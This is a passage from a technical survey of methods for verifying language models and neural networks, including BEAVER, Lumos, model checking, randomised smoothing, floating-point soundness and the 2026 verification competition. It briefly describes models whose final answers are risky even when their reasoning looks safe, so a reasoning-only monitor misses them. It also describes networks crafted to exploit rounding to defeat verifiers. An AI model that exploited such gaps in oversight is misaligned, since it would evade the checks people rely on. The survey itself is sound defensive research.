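BEAVER's guarantee applies only to the exact weights, prompts, oracles and length limits used to compute it. It also holds only if the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, and many services adjust these to make responses more predictable or varied. Developers can run BEAVER on their own models, but outsiders need access to the next-token probabilities.

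The privacy results are also limited because the five examples in each prompt come from the same email domain as the target. A model can often infer the company's address format from these examples, so a correct address does not prove that the model memorised it from its training data.

### From one prompt to many

Because nobody can run BEAVER on every prompt users might write, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task at random from a larger collection and used the results to estimate the share of risky prompts in the whole collection. This estimate is statistical, although the result for each prompt tested is certain.

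For Llama-3.3-70B, 155 of the 300 code prompts (52%) were risky. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to account for the possibility that the sample was unrepresentative, has a lower limit of 46%. If researchers repeated the procedure with many new samples, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

For every model, at least 42% of the prompts on the privacy task were risky. On the toxicity task, this lower limit was between 83% and 90% for three of the models, but only 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both tasks used deliberately hostile prompts, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary use.

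The same approach can test whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task from two reasoning models, then used BEAVER to bound the probabilities of the answers. Among chains that contained secure code, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. For toxicity, the figures were only 5.8% and 3.0% among chains that concluded the model should refuse. A monitor that checks only the reasoning would miss these violations.

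Lumos, from the same university, is a programming language for writing such statistical specifications. The user defines a collection of prompts as a graph whose nodes might be questions or objects in a traffic scene, with edges connecting related nodes. A Lumos program draws random parts of this graph, turns them into independent prompts and runs the model on each. It then counts the acceptable responses and calculates a confidence interval. This requires no access to weights or probabilities, so it works even for models available only through a company's servers.

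Lumos can also express claims about conversations. One specification uses a graph whose nodes are questions meant to elicit harmful information and whose edges connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph gives the sequence of questions, and the model fails if any of its answers is harmful. The specification covers the whole conversation, but its questions come from a fixed graph, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the model's answers.

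Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test Qwen-VL, a model that accepts both images and text, on driving scenes with right turns in the rain. They found with high confidence that at most 10% of its responses were safe. They also combined Lumos with BEAVER and found with 95% confidence that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email addresses under hostile prompts. The 24% is not comparable with the 42% above, which comes from a separate specification and is a share of risky prompts rather than a chance of disclosure.

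All these results depend on which prompts are used. Replacing half of the hostile prompts with harmless ones might roughly halve the failure rate without any change to the model. A certificate is therefore informative only if it comes with a description of how the prompts were selected.

### Model checking for generated text

Model checking is a technique for proving properties of systems that move from one state to another. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to text generation with a tool called LLMCHECKER. Each state is the text generated so far, and each new token leads to another state with the probability the language model gives that token. PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) can express claims such as "with at least a certain probability, the text never contains more male than female terms".

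The complete tree of texts would be far too large, so the tool keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. It stops adding tokens when their combined probability reaches a threshold α or when it has k of them. All other tokens lead to a single end state. Gross and colleagues find that the three most likely tokens of Google's Gemma model have a combined probability of 0.9 on average.

With k = 3, there are up to 59,049 texts of ten tokens and about 3.5 billion texts of 20 tokens. The kept part of the tree also covers less of the model's behaviour as the texts get longer. If each step keeps exactly 90% of the probability, about 35% is left after ten tokens.

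The results are exact for the restricted process but not for the model itself. If the tool finds that biased text has a probability of zero, none of the texts it kept is biased. In the example, the model itself could still produce biased text with a probability of up to 65%. Gross and colleagues applied the method to several models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar construction to bound the probability that the model produces an acceptable text. Every text in the reduced tree keeps its original probability, so the total probability of the acceptable texts in the tree is a lower bound. Adding the probability that the method diverted to other end states gives an upper bound. The method uses the lower bounds to count how many inputs meet a required probability, so the true number is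 at least as high as the count.

BEAVER's calculation is similar, but it chooses which branch to explore next by the branch's total probability instead of applying the same cut-off at every step. PCTL makes it easier to state when something should happen in a text, though an oracle that checks every prefix of a response, as in the toxicity task, can express some of the same requirements.

### Weighted automata

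An automaton is a much simpler machine than a neural network. It has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads a text. In a weighted automaton, each move has a numerical weight. To find the weight of a text, one multiplies the weights along each possible path, including a starting and a final weight, and adds the products. Algorithms for comparing and analysing such machines have existed for decades, so a language model that could be replaced by a weighted automaton would be much easier to verify.

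Agarwal and colleagues first observe that a recurrent network can compute attention with a running total. Suppose two tokens have exponentiated scores 1 and 3 and values 10 and 2. After the first token, the average is 10. The second token has three quarters of the total weight, so the new average is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4, which is exactly the output of attention. Their published formula then divides by the total weight again, which appears to be a slip because the running average is already normalised.

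The equivalence is limited because the scores depend on the query, which comes from the last token. A network that reads from left to right would therefore need a separate running average for every possible last token. The analysis also covers only one attention layer, without the feed-forward part or layer normalisation.

To extract an automaton, the method builds a table with a row for every beginning of a text and a column for every ending. Each cell contains the network's output for the combined text. If the rows are all combinations of a few basic rows, a small automaton can reproduce the network's outputs. Otherwise, the method uses the closest approximation of a chosen size.

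This table is impractical for a real vocabulary. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most one token, it has about 2.5 billion cells. If each can have up to two tokens, it has about 6 × 10^18 cells.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test that uses only a model's outputs to check whether their distribution is close to that of an automaton. They measure the distance by adding up the differences in probability over all texts. If this distance is at most 0.02, the probability of any event differs between the model and the automaton by at most half that, 0.01. A user who proves that the automaton never produces a forbidden phrase could then conclude that the model produces it with probability at most 1%. No known automaton approximates a production model this closely.

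### Randomised smoothing for text

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by running it on many random versions of an input and taking a vote. It requires no knowledge of the weights, so the classifier can be any size. Wadhwa and colleagues cite studies that use such methods, or plain sampling, to certify language models against changes to tokens or embeddings.

A simple version for text hides most of the tokens. Suppose a message has 20 tokens, and the classifier votes on random selections of five. If an attacker changes one token, three quarters of the possible selections don't include it, so their votes stay the same. The vote can shift by at most 25 percentage points. A label that had more than 75% of the vote therefore keeps its majority, whichever token the attacker replaces and whatever the new token is. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this guarantee covers about a million altered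 messages.

A certificate for two changed tokens requires the label to get about 95% of the original vote. No certificate is possible for three, because 60% of the selections include at least one of the changed tokens. Showing the classifier fewer tokens at a time would let a certificate cover more changes but make the task harder.

The guarantee is usually statistical because the program estimates the vote from a sample. This example has only 15,504 possible selections, so the program could count the votes from all of them and obtain a result that is certain. This would be impossible for a message of 1,000 tokens.

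The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, and every decision requires many runs. The method also needs a small number of possible answers, so it suits a filter that labels requests acceptable or unacceptable. It does not transfer easily to free text, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice.

### Compact proofs from interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its individual parts compute. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses such explanations to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward part. The transformers' task is to find the largest of several numbers.

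If there are 64 possible numbers and each list contains four of them, running the network on all 16.8 million lists proves its exact accuracy, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the list. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. For example, if the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof could check how attention changes for the 4,096 pairs of numbers and use worst-case bounds to extend the result to complete lists.

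The experiments provided preliminary evidence that a better understanding of a network leads to shorter proofs. Researchers can also use the quality of the bound to grade an explanation, because a wrong or incomplete explanation leads to a weak bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method of grading and lists two later studies, from 2024 and 2025, that use it.

The main obstacle is the part of the weights that no explanation covers. Each unexplained remainder may be small, but a proof has to cover the case where they all push the network towards the wrong answer. These worst-case errors add up even in a network with one layer. In practice the remainders probably cancel out to some extent, but a proof cannot rely on this without justification. Future work could estimate the typical case instead of the worst case, but the result would no longer be a strict proof.

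### Certain and statistical guarantees compared

The next table compares the guarantees. "Outputs" includes the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Certain or statistical | What it analyses | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | all points in a box of 30 numbers | certain | weights of the classifier | 4,226 parameters |
| BEAVER | all responses to one prompt, up to a length limit | certain bounds on a probability | outputs | 4 to 70 billion parameters |
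| Lumos | a collection of prompts | statistical | outputs | any model that accepts prompts |
| Lumos with BEAVER | a collection of prompts and all short responses to each | certain for each sampled prompt, statistical for the collection | outputs | 4 billion parameters |
| Bounded PCTL checking | the most likely continuations of one text | certain for the continuations it keeps | outputs | versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and others |
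| Weighted automata | texts up to a length limit | approximation, with a statistical test | outputs, after a mathematical analysis of attention | one-layer transformers, in theory |
| Randomised smoothing | all changes to a limited number of tokens | usually statistical | outputs | any classifier, but only with voting |
| Compact proofs | all inputs of a simple task | certain | weights | one-layer transformers without a feed-forward part |

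The methods in this table that work on models with billions of parameters all analyse outputs rather than weights. Their guarantees cover either one prompt or a random sample of prompts, not every prompt in a large set.

Even a proven guarantee may only be about a probability. BEAVER might prove that the probability of an acceptable response is between 63% and 82%, which is too low to be reassuring. A statistical certificate adds the risk that the sample was misleading. A company that published 20 independent certificates at 95% confidence should expect up to one of them to be wrong on average.

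Statistical certificates also require many test prompts when failures must be very rare. If 300 random prompts produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. To show that it is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million prompts without a failure. Even then, the model could fail every time on a prompt that had less than a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, and an attacker who found that prompt could use it repeatedly.

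## Does the argument that verification cannot reach production models hold?

The obstacles described so far are often combined into a general argument against verifying production models. It has four premises:

1. Verification is intractable. No known algorithm settles every question about a neural network quickly, and for some architectures no algorithm can settle every question at all.
2. The bounds that verifiers compute become useless as networks grow.
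3. A proof concerns an idealised network that calculates with real numbers, not the software that runs on a server.
4. More engineering will not help, because the missing part is mathematics.

The argument's conclusion is that nobody will be able to verify a production model. Most of what a language model should do also lacks a formal specification, but this is a separate objection that would remain even if all four premises were false.

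### Is the problem intractable?

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. For a ReLU network, the proposed solution is a counterexample, which a computer can check by running the network once. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most computer scientists believe they have no fast general method.

The SAT ReLU benchmark shows how a hard problem can turn into a question about a network. It starts from logical formulas with v variables, each true or false, and c clauses of three entries, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The formula is true if every clause is true. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester encodes each formula as a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden ReLUs and two outputs. An encoding of this size can work as follows, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

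- Each clause gets one ReLU, which returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause above, this is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).
- The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- The inputs may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so each variable gets two more ReLUs to detect values in between. The expression ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive elsewhere. The second output, y₂, adds up these expressions.

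A counterexample is an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which is the same as an assignment that makes the formula true.

Half of the benchmark's 100 formulas have such an assignment. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026, NNV and its Python successor n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the other 50 properties. PyRAT also found all 50 counterexamples and proved 39 of the other properties. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but no known method always gives short evidence that none exists.

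The benchmark is weak evidence of how hard verification is in practice. Manino designed it to catch wrong answers, and programs built to solve logical formulas easily handle 100 variables. Random formulas of this type are hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, and the benchmark's formulas have between one and five.

NP-completeness also applies to the ACAS Xu networks, yet three tools settled all 186 instances involving them. NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, whereas a user wants an answer about one network and one property, and the worst cases may be rare among trained networks. But this shows only that production models could be easier to verify than the worst case. The instances that remain undecided on small transformers give little reason to expect that verifying production models will be easy.

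### Undecidable questions and finite precision

Some questions about sequence models are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer all of them correctly, however long it runs. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text, of any length, makes a transformer encoder give a certain output. An encoder reads a text and classifies it. For a spam filter, the question could be whether any message containing a given set of suspicious words gets through.

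The proof uses a puzzle about laying tiles so that neighbouring tiles match, which no algorithm can solve in every case. A transformer can read a proposed layout as text and accept it only if the layout is valid. A verifier that could always determine whether the transformer accepts any text at all would therefore solve the puzzle in every case.

The proof requires the transformer to use hardmax, a version of softmax that gives all the weight to the tokens with the highest score. The transformer must also receive each token's position and the sum of all positions up to that point, and these numbers grow without limit. The question remains undecidable even when precision is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

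Sälzer and colleagues show that the question becomes decidable when numbers have a fixed number of bits, even for texts of unlimited length. With 16 bits, for example, there are only 65,536 different numbers, so the values that mark positions must eventually repeat. The question also becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length, since a program could try every text.

*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) finds the same pattern for state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. A state of 16 eight-bit numbers has 2^128 possible values. That number is enormous but finite, so the model behaves like an automaton.

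Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that a recurrent network with exact fractions as weights and states can simulate any computer program. The digits of a single state number can store unlimited memory, and the network can shift them by multiplying. General questions about such networks are therefore undecidable. If each number has a fixed number of bits, the memory is finite and this construction fails.

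| Model | Text length | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder with hardmax | unlimited | exact | undecidable |
| Transformer encoder with hardmax | unlimited | bits grow with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | limited | any computable | decidable, NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Transformer encoder, repeating position values | unlimited | fixed number of bits | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
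| Transformer encoder, any position values | unlimited | fixed number of bits | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| State-space model | unlimited | no fixed limit | undecidable |
| State-space model | limited | no fixed limit | decidable, NP-complete or between PSPACE and NEXPTIME |
| State-space model | unlimited | fixed number of bits | decidable, PSPACE-complete or in EXPSPACE |
| Recurrent network | unlimited | exact | undecidable |

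NEXPTIME contains problems whose proposed solutions may take exponential time to check. Mathematicians have proved that its hardest problems have no efficient algorithm, but for NP this is only widely believed. PSPACE problems need moderate memory but may need exponential time, and EXPSPACE problems may also need exponential memory.

When a row for limited texts gives two results, they measure the size of the problem differently. A limit of 1,000,000 tokens takes only seven digits to write, so a short description can allow very long texts. The problem belongs to the harder class if its size is measured by the number of digits, and is NP-complete if its size is measured by the number of tokens.

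Production models have a maximum text length and calculate with a fixed number of bits, so questions about a single run of such a model are decidable. But checking every possible text is impractical, because there are already about 10^47 texts of ten GPT-2 tokens. Sälzer and colleagues call sound and complete reasoning about fixed-precision transformers practically intractable.

Their theorems concern verifiers that are automatic, sound and complete. The theorems do not rule out a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown", or a proof about a small set of inputs of fixed length. The first premise is therefore true of a tool that has to answer every question, but it does not show that a particular useful property of a production model cannot be proved.

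### Do bounds become useless as networks grow?

The experiments on GPT-2 support this premise, since the proofs covered only changes too small to replace a word. But how loose the bounds are depends on the model's weights as well as its size, and developers can influence the weights through training.

One approach limits how much the whole network's output can change when its input changes. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose a classifier's best score leads the others by at least 3, and this lead is a 10-Lipschitz function of the input. Then no input change smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer, and certifying this takes a single division, 3/10.

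But the constants of successive layers multiply. If each of 24 layers can double a change, the guaranteed constant for the network is 2^24, or about 17 million, and the certified distance in the example shrinks to less than 0.0000002. The real network may be far less sensitive, because the worst directions of different layers rarely line up, but the guarantee must cover the case where they do. Keeping every layer's constant at 1 avoids this growth, but then no layer can amplify a small difference that matters.

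Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured this cost in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*. Their 10-Lipschitz transformer with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for a standard model of similar size. When they relaxed the constraints enough to match the standard model's accuracy, the guaranteed Lipschitz constant rose to about 10^264, which is too large to be useful as a certificate.

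Agarwal and colleagues give three reasons to expect poor results from such global limits. Distances between embeddings do not correspond well to changes in a text, the bounds compound from layer to layer, and the limits prevent sharp attention. The last point follows from softmax. With two tokens, moving an attention weight from 1% to 99% requires the difference between their scores to rise by about 9.2. If a small change in the input has to redirect attention, the scores must change steeply, which a low Lipschitz constant prevents. Agarwal and colleagues cite other work for their view and report no experiments of their own, but the 2025 results for the 145-million-parameter model are consistent with it.

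Certified training is less restrictive, because it penalises loose bounds only around the training examples. It has been used on transformers on a small scale. One of the two networks in the ViT benchmark was trained partly with interval bounds, which were given a weight of only 0.01. That network was slightly more accurate on unchanged images than the other, but the two also differ in other ways, so this does not show that the interval bounds did not reduce accuracy.

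The method would be harder to apply to a language model. Many texts have several plausible next words with almost equal probabilities, so a tiny change to the input may legitimately change which word is most likely. Local robustness does not hold in these cases, and no training method can make it provable without changing what the model predicts. A developer could restrict the training to cases with a clear answer, such as refusing a certain type of request. However, no developer is known to have trained a production language model this way, and verification sometimes timed out even on small image classifiers trained to be verifiable.

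Another response is to verify a network in parts. Duong et al. do this in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, because verifiers run out of memory on large networks. For example, if the first part always produces values between 0 and 2, and the second part gives an acceptable output for all values between 0 and 2, then the whole network meets the specification. The verifier can prove these two claims separately, so it never has to hold the whole problem in memory.

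The range in the middle must be wide enough for the first claim to hold and narrow enough for the second. The tool, CoVeNN, therefore starts with an assumed range and refines it when a proof fails. On seven networks with 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers. Memory was evidently a large part of the difficulty on these networks, and a better method removed some of that difficulty.

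Dividing a transformer also loosens the attention bounds, because simple ranges at the boundary between parts lose the dependencies that tight bounds need. CoVeNN's success shows that memory limits are not fixed, but loose attention bounds are a separate problem. The second premise describes networks trained in the usual way well today. It is unknown whether it would hold for a large model designed for verification, though the known loss of accuracy from such designs is large.

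### Does a proof apply to the deployed network?

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

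A network can include this sum in its weighted sums and use the result as a switch. It would then behave well on a computer that adds in one order and badly on one that adds in another. A verifier that uses real-number arithmetic would compute only the exact result, 1.

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2020, when *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* presented an efficient search for inputs that violate a supposedly proven property and reported successful attacks on two verifiers.

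The 2025 paper *No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output of the idealised network, even though the verifier calculates with rounding. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants. Its attacks use networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly.

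The order of operations is not always known in advance. There are about 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and a weighted sum in a language model has thousands of terms. On a server that processes many requests together, the order can depend on how many requests arrive at once, so the same prompt may produce slightly different numbers from one run to the next.

For a network that nobody has manipulated, these differences are usually tiny and matter only if a property holds by a very small margin. Language models are more exposed than most networks because they often use 16-bit formats. In one common format, bfloat16, a single rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. If two next tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then continues from a different token.

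Verifiers can account for rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for calculations on a CPU, but in the competition the tool also used a GPU for speed. To cover a deployed model, a verifier would have to account for that model's rounding errors as well as its own. An error allowance large enough for every possible order of addition would do this, but it would make the bounds looser.

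Another option is to verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems written in C, which range from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The paper tests eight general software verifiers on these problems. The verifiers analyze the floating-point operations that the code performs. The largest of these networks has about one eight-hundredth of the parameters of VGGNet16, so this approach currently works at a much smaller scale than other verifiers have reached.

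### How the competition checks answers

Rounding also affects the competition's results. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification's limits only slightly. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property can be true for the original limits and false for the relaxed ones. One tool could then prove the property while another falsified it, and both answers would count as correct.

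Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on this input with a fixed version of a reference program. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the output also meets the conditions for a counterexample exactly, the answer is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output misses these conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof.
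- Otherwise, the answer is incorrect.

Two tools can therefore both earn points for contradictory answers. This seems to have happened on the adaptive cruise control benchmark, which has 50 properties. The organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT with 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property counted as both proven and falsified. The organisers call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that very close cases depend on how the reference program rounds.

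Verifiers can also have ordinary programming errors. Zhou et al. (2025), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks to contain hidden counterexamples and used them to expose such errors in leading verifiers.

The version in the 2026 competition has 60 properties, and according to its description, only some have hidden counterexamples. Five tools proved 14 properties each.

| Tool | Proven | Falsified | Penalties |
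|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the regular track on this benchmark, which its own team had proposed. A penalty does not always mean a false proof, because a tool also receives one if it reports a counterexample that is invalid or missing. For example, most of the 955 penalties of Agate, an early-stage tool, probably come from an error in the part of the program that writes out counterexamples.

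The organisers still judge proofs by whether another tool finds a valid counterexample. They plan to explore using known answers instead for benchmarks that have them. Until then, some false proofs may go undetected even on a benchmark designed to reveal them.

A more thorough solution is to require a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. In the first example of a hand proof, f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, the evidence consists of two facts, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0.1, and their multipliers, 2 and 1. Together these give f(x) ≥ 0.4. For a ReLU network, a proof would list the cases and give such multipliers for each. The checker only has to check the sums and confirm that no case is missing, so an error in the verifier can't cause a false proof to be accepted.

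Several research groups have developed methods of this kind, and the organisers name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. Proof size is one obstacle. The earlier Lyapunov benchmark used tiny networks but required 142 million subproblems, so at one kilobyte each, the proofs would take up 142 gigabytes. A checkable proof also doesn't solve the rounding problem by itself, since it may be a correct proof about the idealised network, which ignores rounding.

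The third premise is correct for most current proofs, but the limit it describes is not permanent. A developer who fixed the hardware, the software and the order of operations would have a precisely defined function to verify. This would make the service slower and the proof harder, and nobody has done it for a large model.

### Is the missing part mathematics?

Vibecheck is an unusual test of how much engineering effort matters. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8. It combines a GPU-based branch-and-bound method, which they call "maybe new", with known techniques, including bound propagation with adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer solving.

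It came second on both tracks in 2026. On the regular track it scored 2,278.6 points, 97% of α,β-CROWN's total and well ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6. It had no penalties. The older tool nnenum, also from Stony Brook University, finished eleventh with 489.3 points, though it used only CPUs and entered about half as many benchmarks.

The result shows that experts can now reproduce most of the field's accumulated engineering in a short time. It does not show that anyone with a coding assistant could build such a tool, because Bak has worked on verification for years, helped create nnenum and proposed several of the benchmarks.

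If a lack of programming effort were the main obstacle, a tool built so quickly might have passed the leader on the difficult benchmarks. Instead, the two tools stopped at similar points:

| Benchmark | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| CORA | 180 | 152 | 152 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 38 | 33 |
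| ViT | 200 | 123 | 111 |

This pattern supports the fourth premise, because two separately written programs that use similar mathematics have similar limits. It is not conclusive, because two months is a short time and the benchmarks allow only minutes per instance, so faster code alone may solve some of the unsolved instances.

The field's history is also evidence against a sharp division between mathematics and engineering. Moving bound propagation to GPUs was largely an engineering achievement, and it changed which networks verifiers could handle. The new bounds for softmax and whole attention heads are mathematics, and they appeared within a year. The fourth premise, even if true, is only about what kind of work is missing. To conclude that verification can never reach production models, we would need a reason why the missing mathematics cannot exist, and the complexity results do not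 provide one.

Checkable proofs are more important for Vibecheck because an AI system wrote most of it, so its human developers may know the code less well than if they had written it themselves. With an independent checker, users would not have to trust either the developers or the AI system.

### Advocates and critics of provable safety

The best-known advocates of provable safety do not rely on verifying a large model's weights directly. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that the only way to guarantee control over very capable AI is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. They expected this to become feasible soon, because AI systems could search for the proofs while a simple program checked them. They also hoped that mechanistic interpretability would make it possible to extract what a network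 has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, urging researchers to "let go of this obsession" with deploying powerful neural networks directly. A network could instead write a program, which people would deploy with a proof that it is correct. He reports that AI-written verified code has success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, three languages for which tools can check such proofs. His collaborators are working on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal.

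Others expect similar progress for ordinary software. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reports a prediction by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI will make formal verification mainstream. Code written by language models benefits from stricter checks, and those models make verification languages easier to use.

This approach avoids all four premises because the proof is about a program of manageable size. A verified program can replace a network for tasks that someone can specify and write as code, such as sorting data or encrypting a message. No one has turned a language model's general conversational ability into such a program, and the work on compact proofs shows how much of even a one-layer transformer can remain unexplained. Verified code is therefore an alternative to a production model for some purposes, rather than a way to verify one.

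*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be certain or probabilistic. The verifier can also check the actions a system proposes, which avoids having to analyse a trillion parameters, but most of the difficulty then lies in the world model.

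In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers lie in the physical world, which any model describes only approximately. Proving that an AI system could not help to cause a pandemic, for instance, would require a reliable model of human biology. He also doubts that AI will be able to supply such models before it becomes dangerous. His objection would stand even if a verifier could quickly handle the largest language model.

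Advocates of verification can answer that some useful claims can be verified without a model of the world. Whether a program leaks a key or a response contains a listed email address depends only on the software. Dickson's argument has little force against such guarantees, but it is strong against a promise that a general-purpose AI system will cause no harm.
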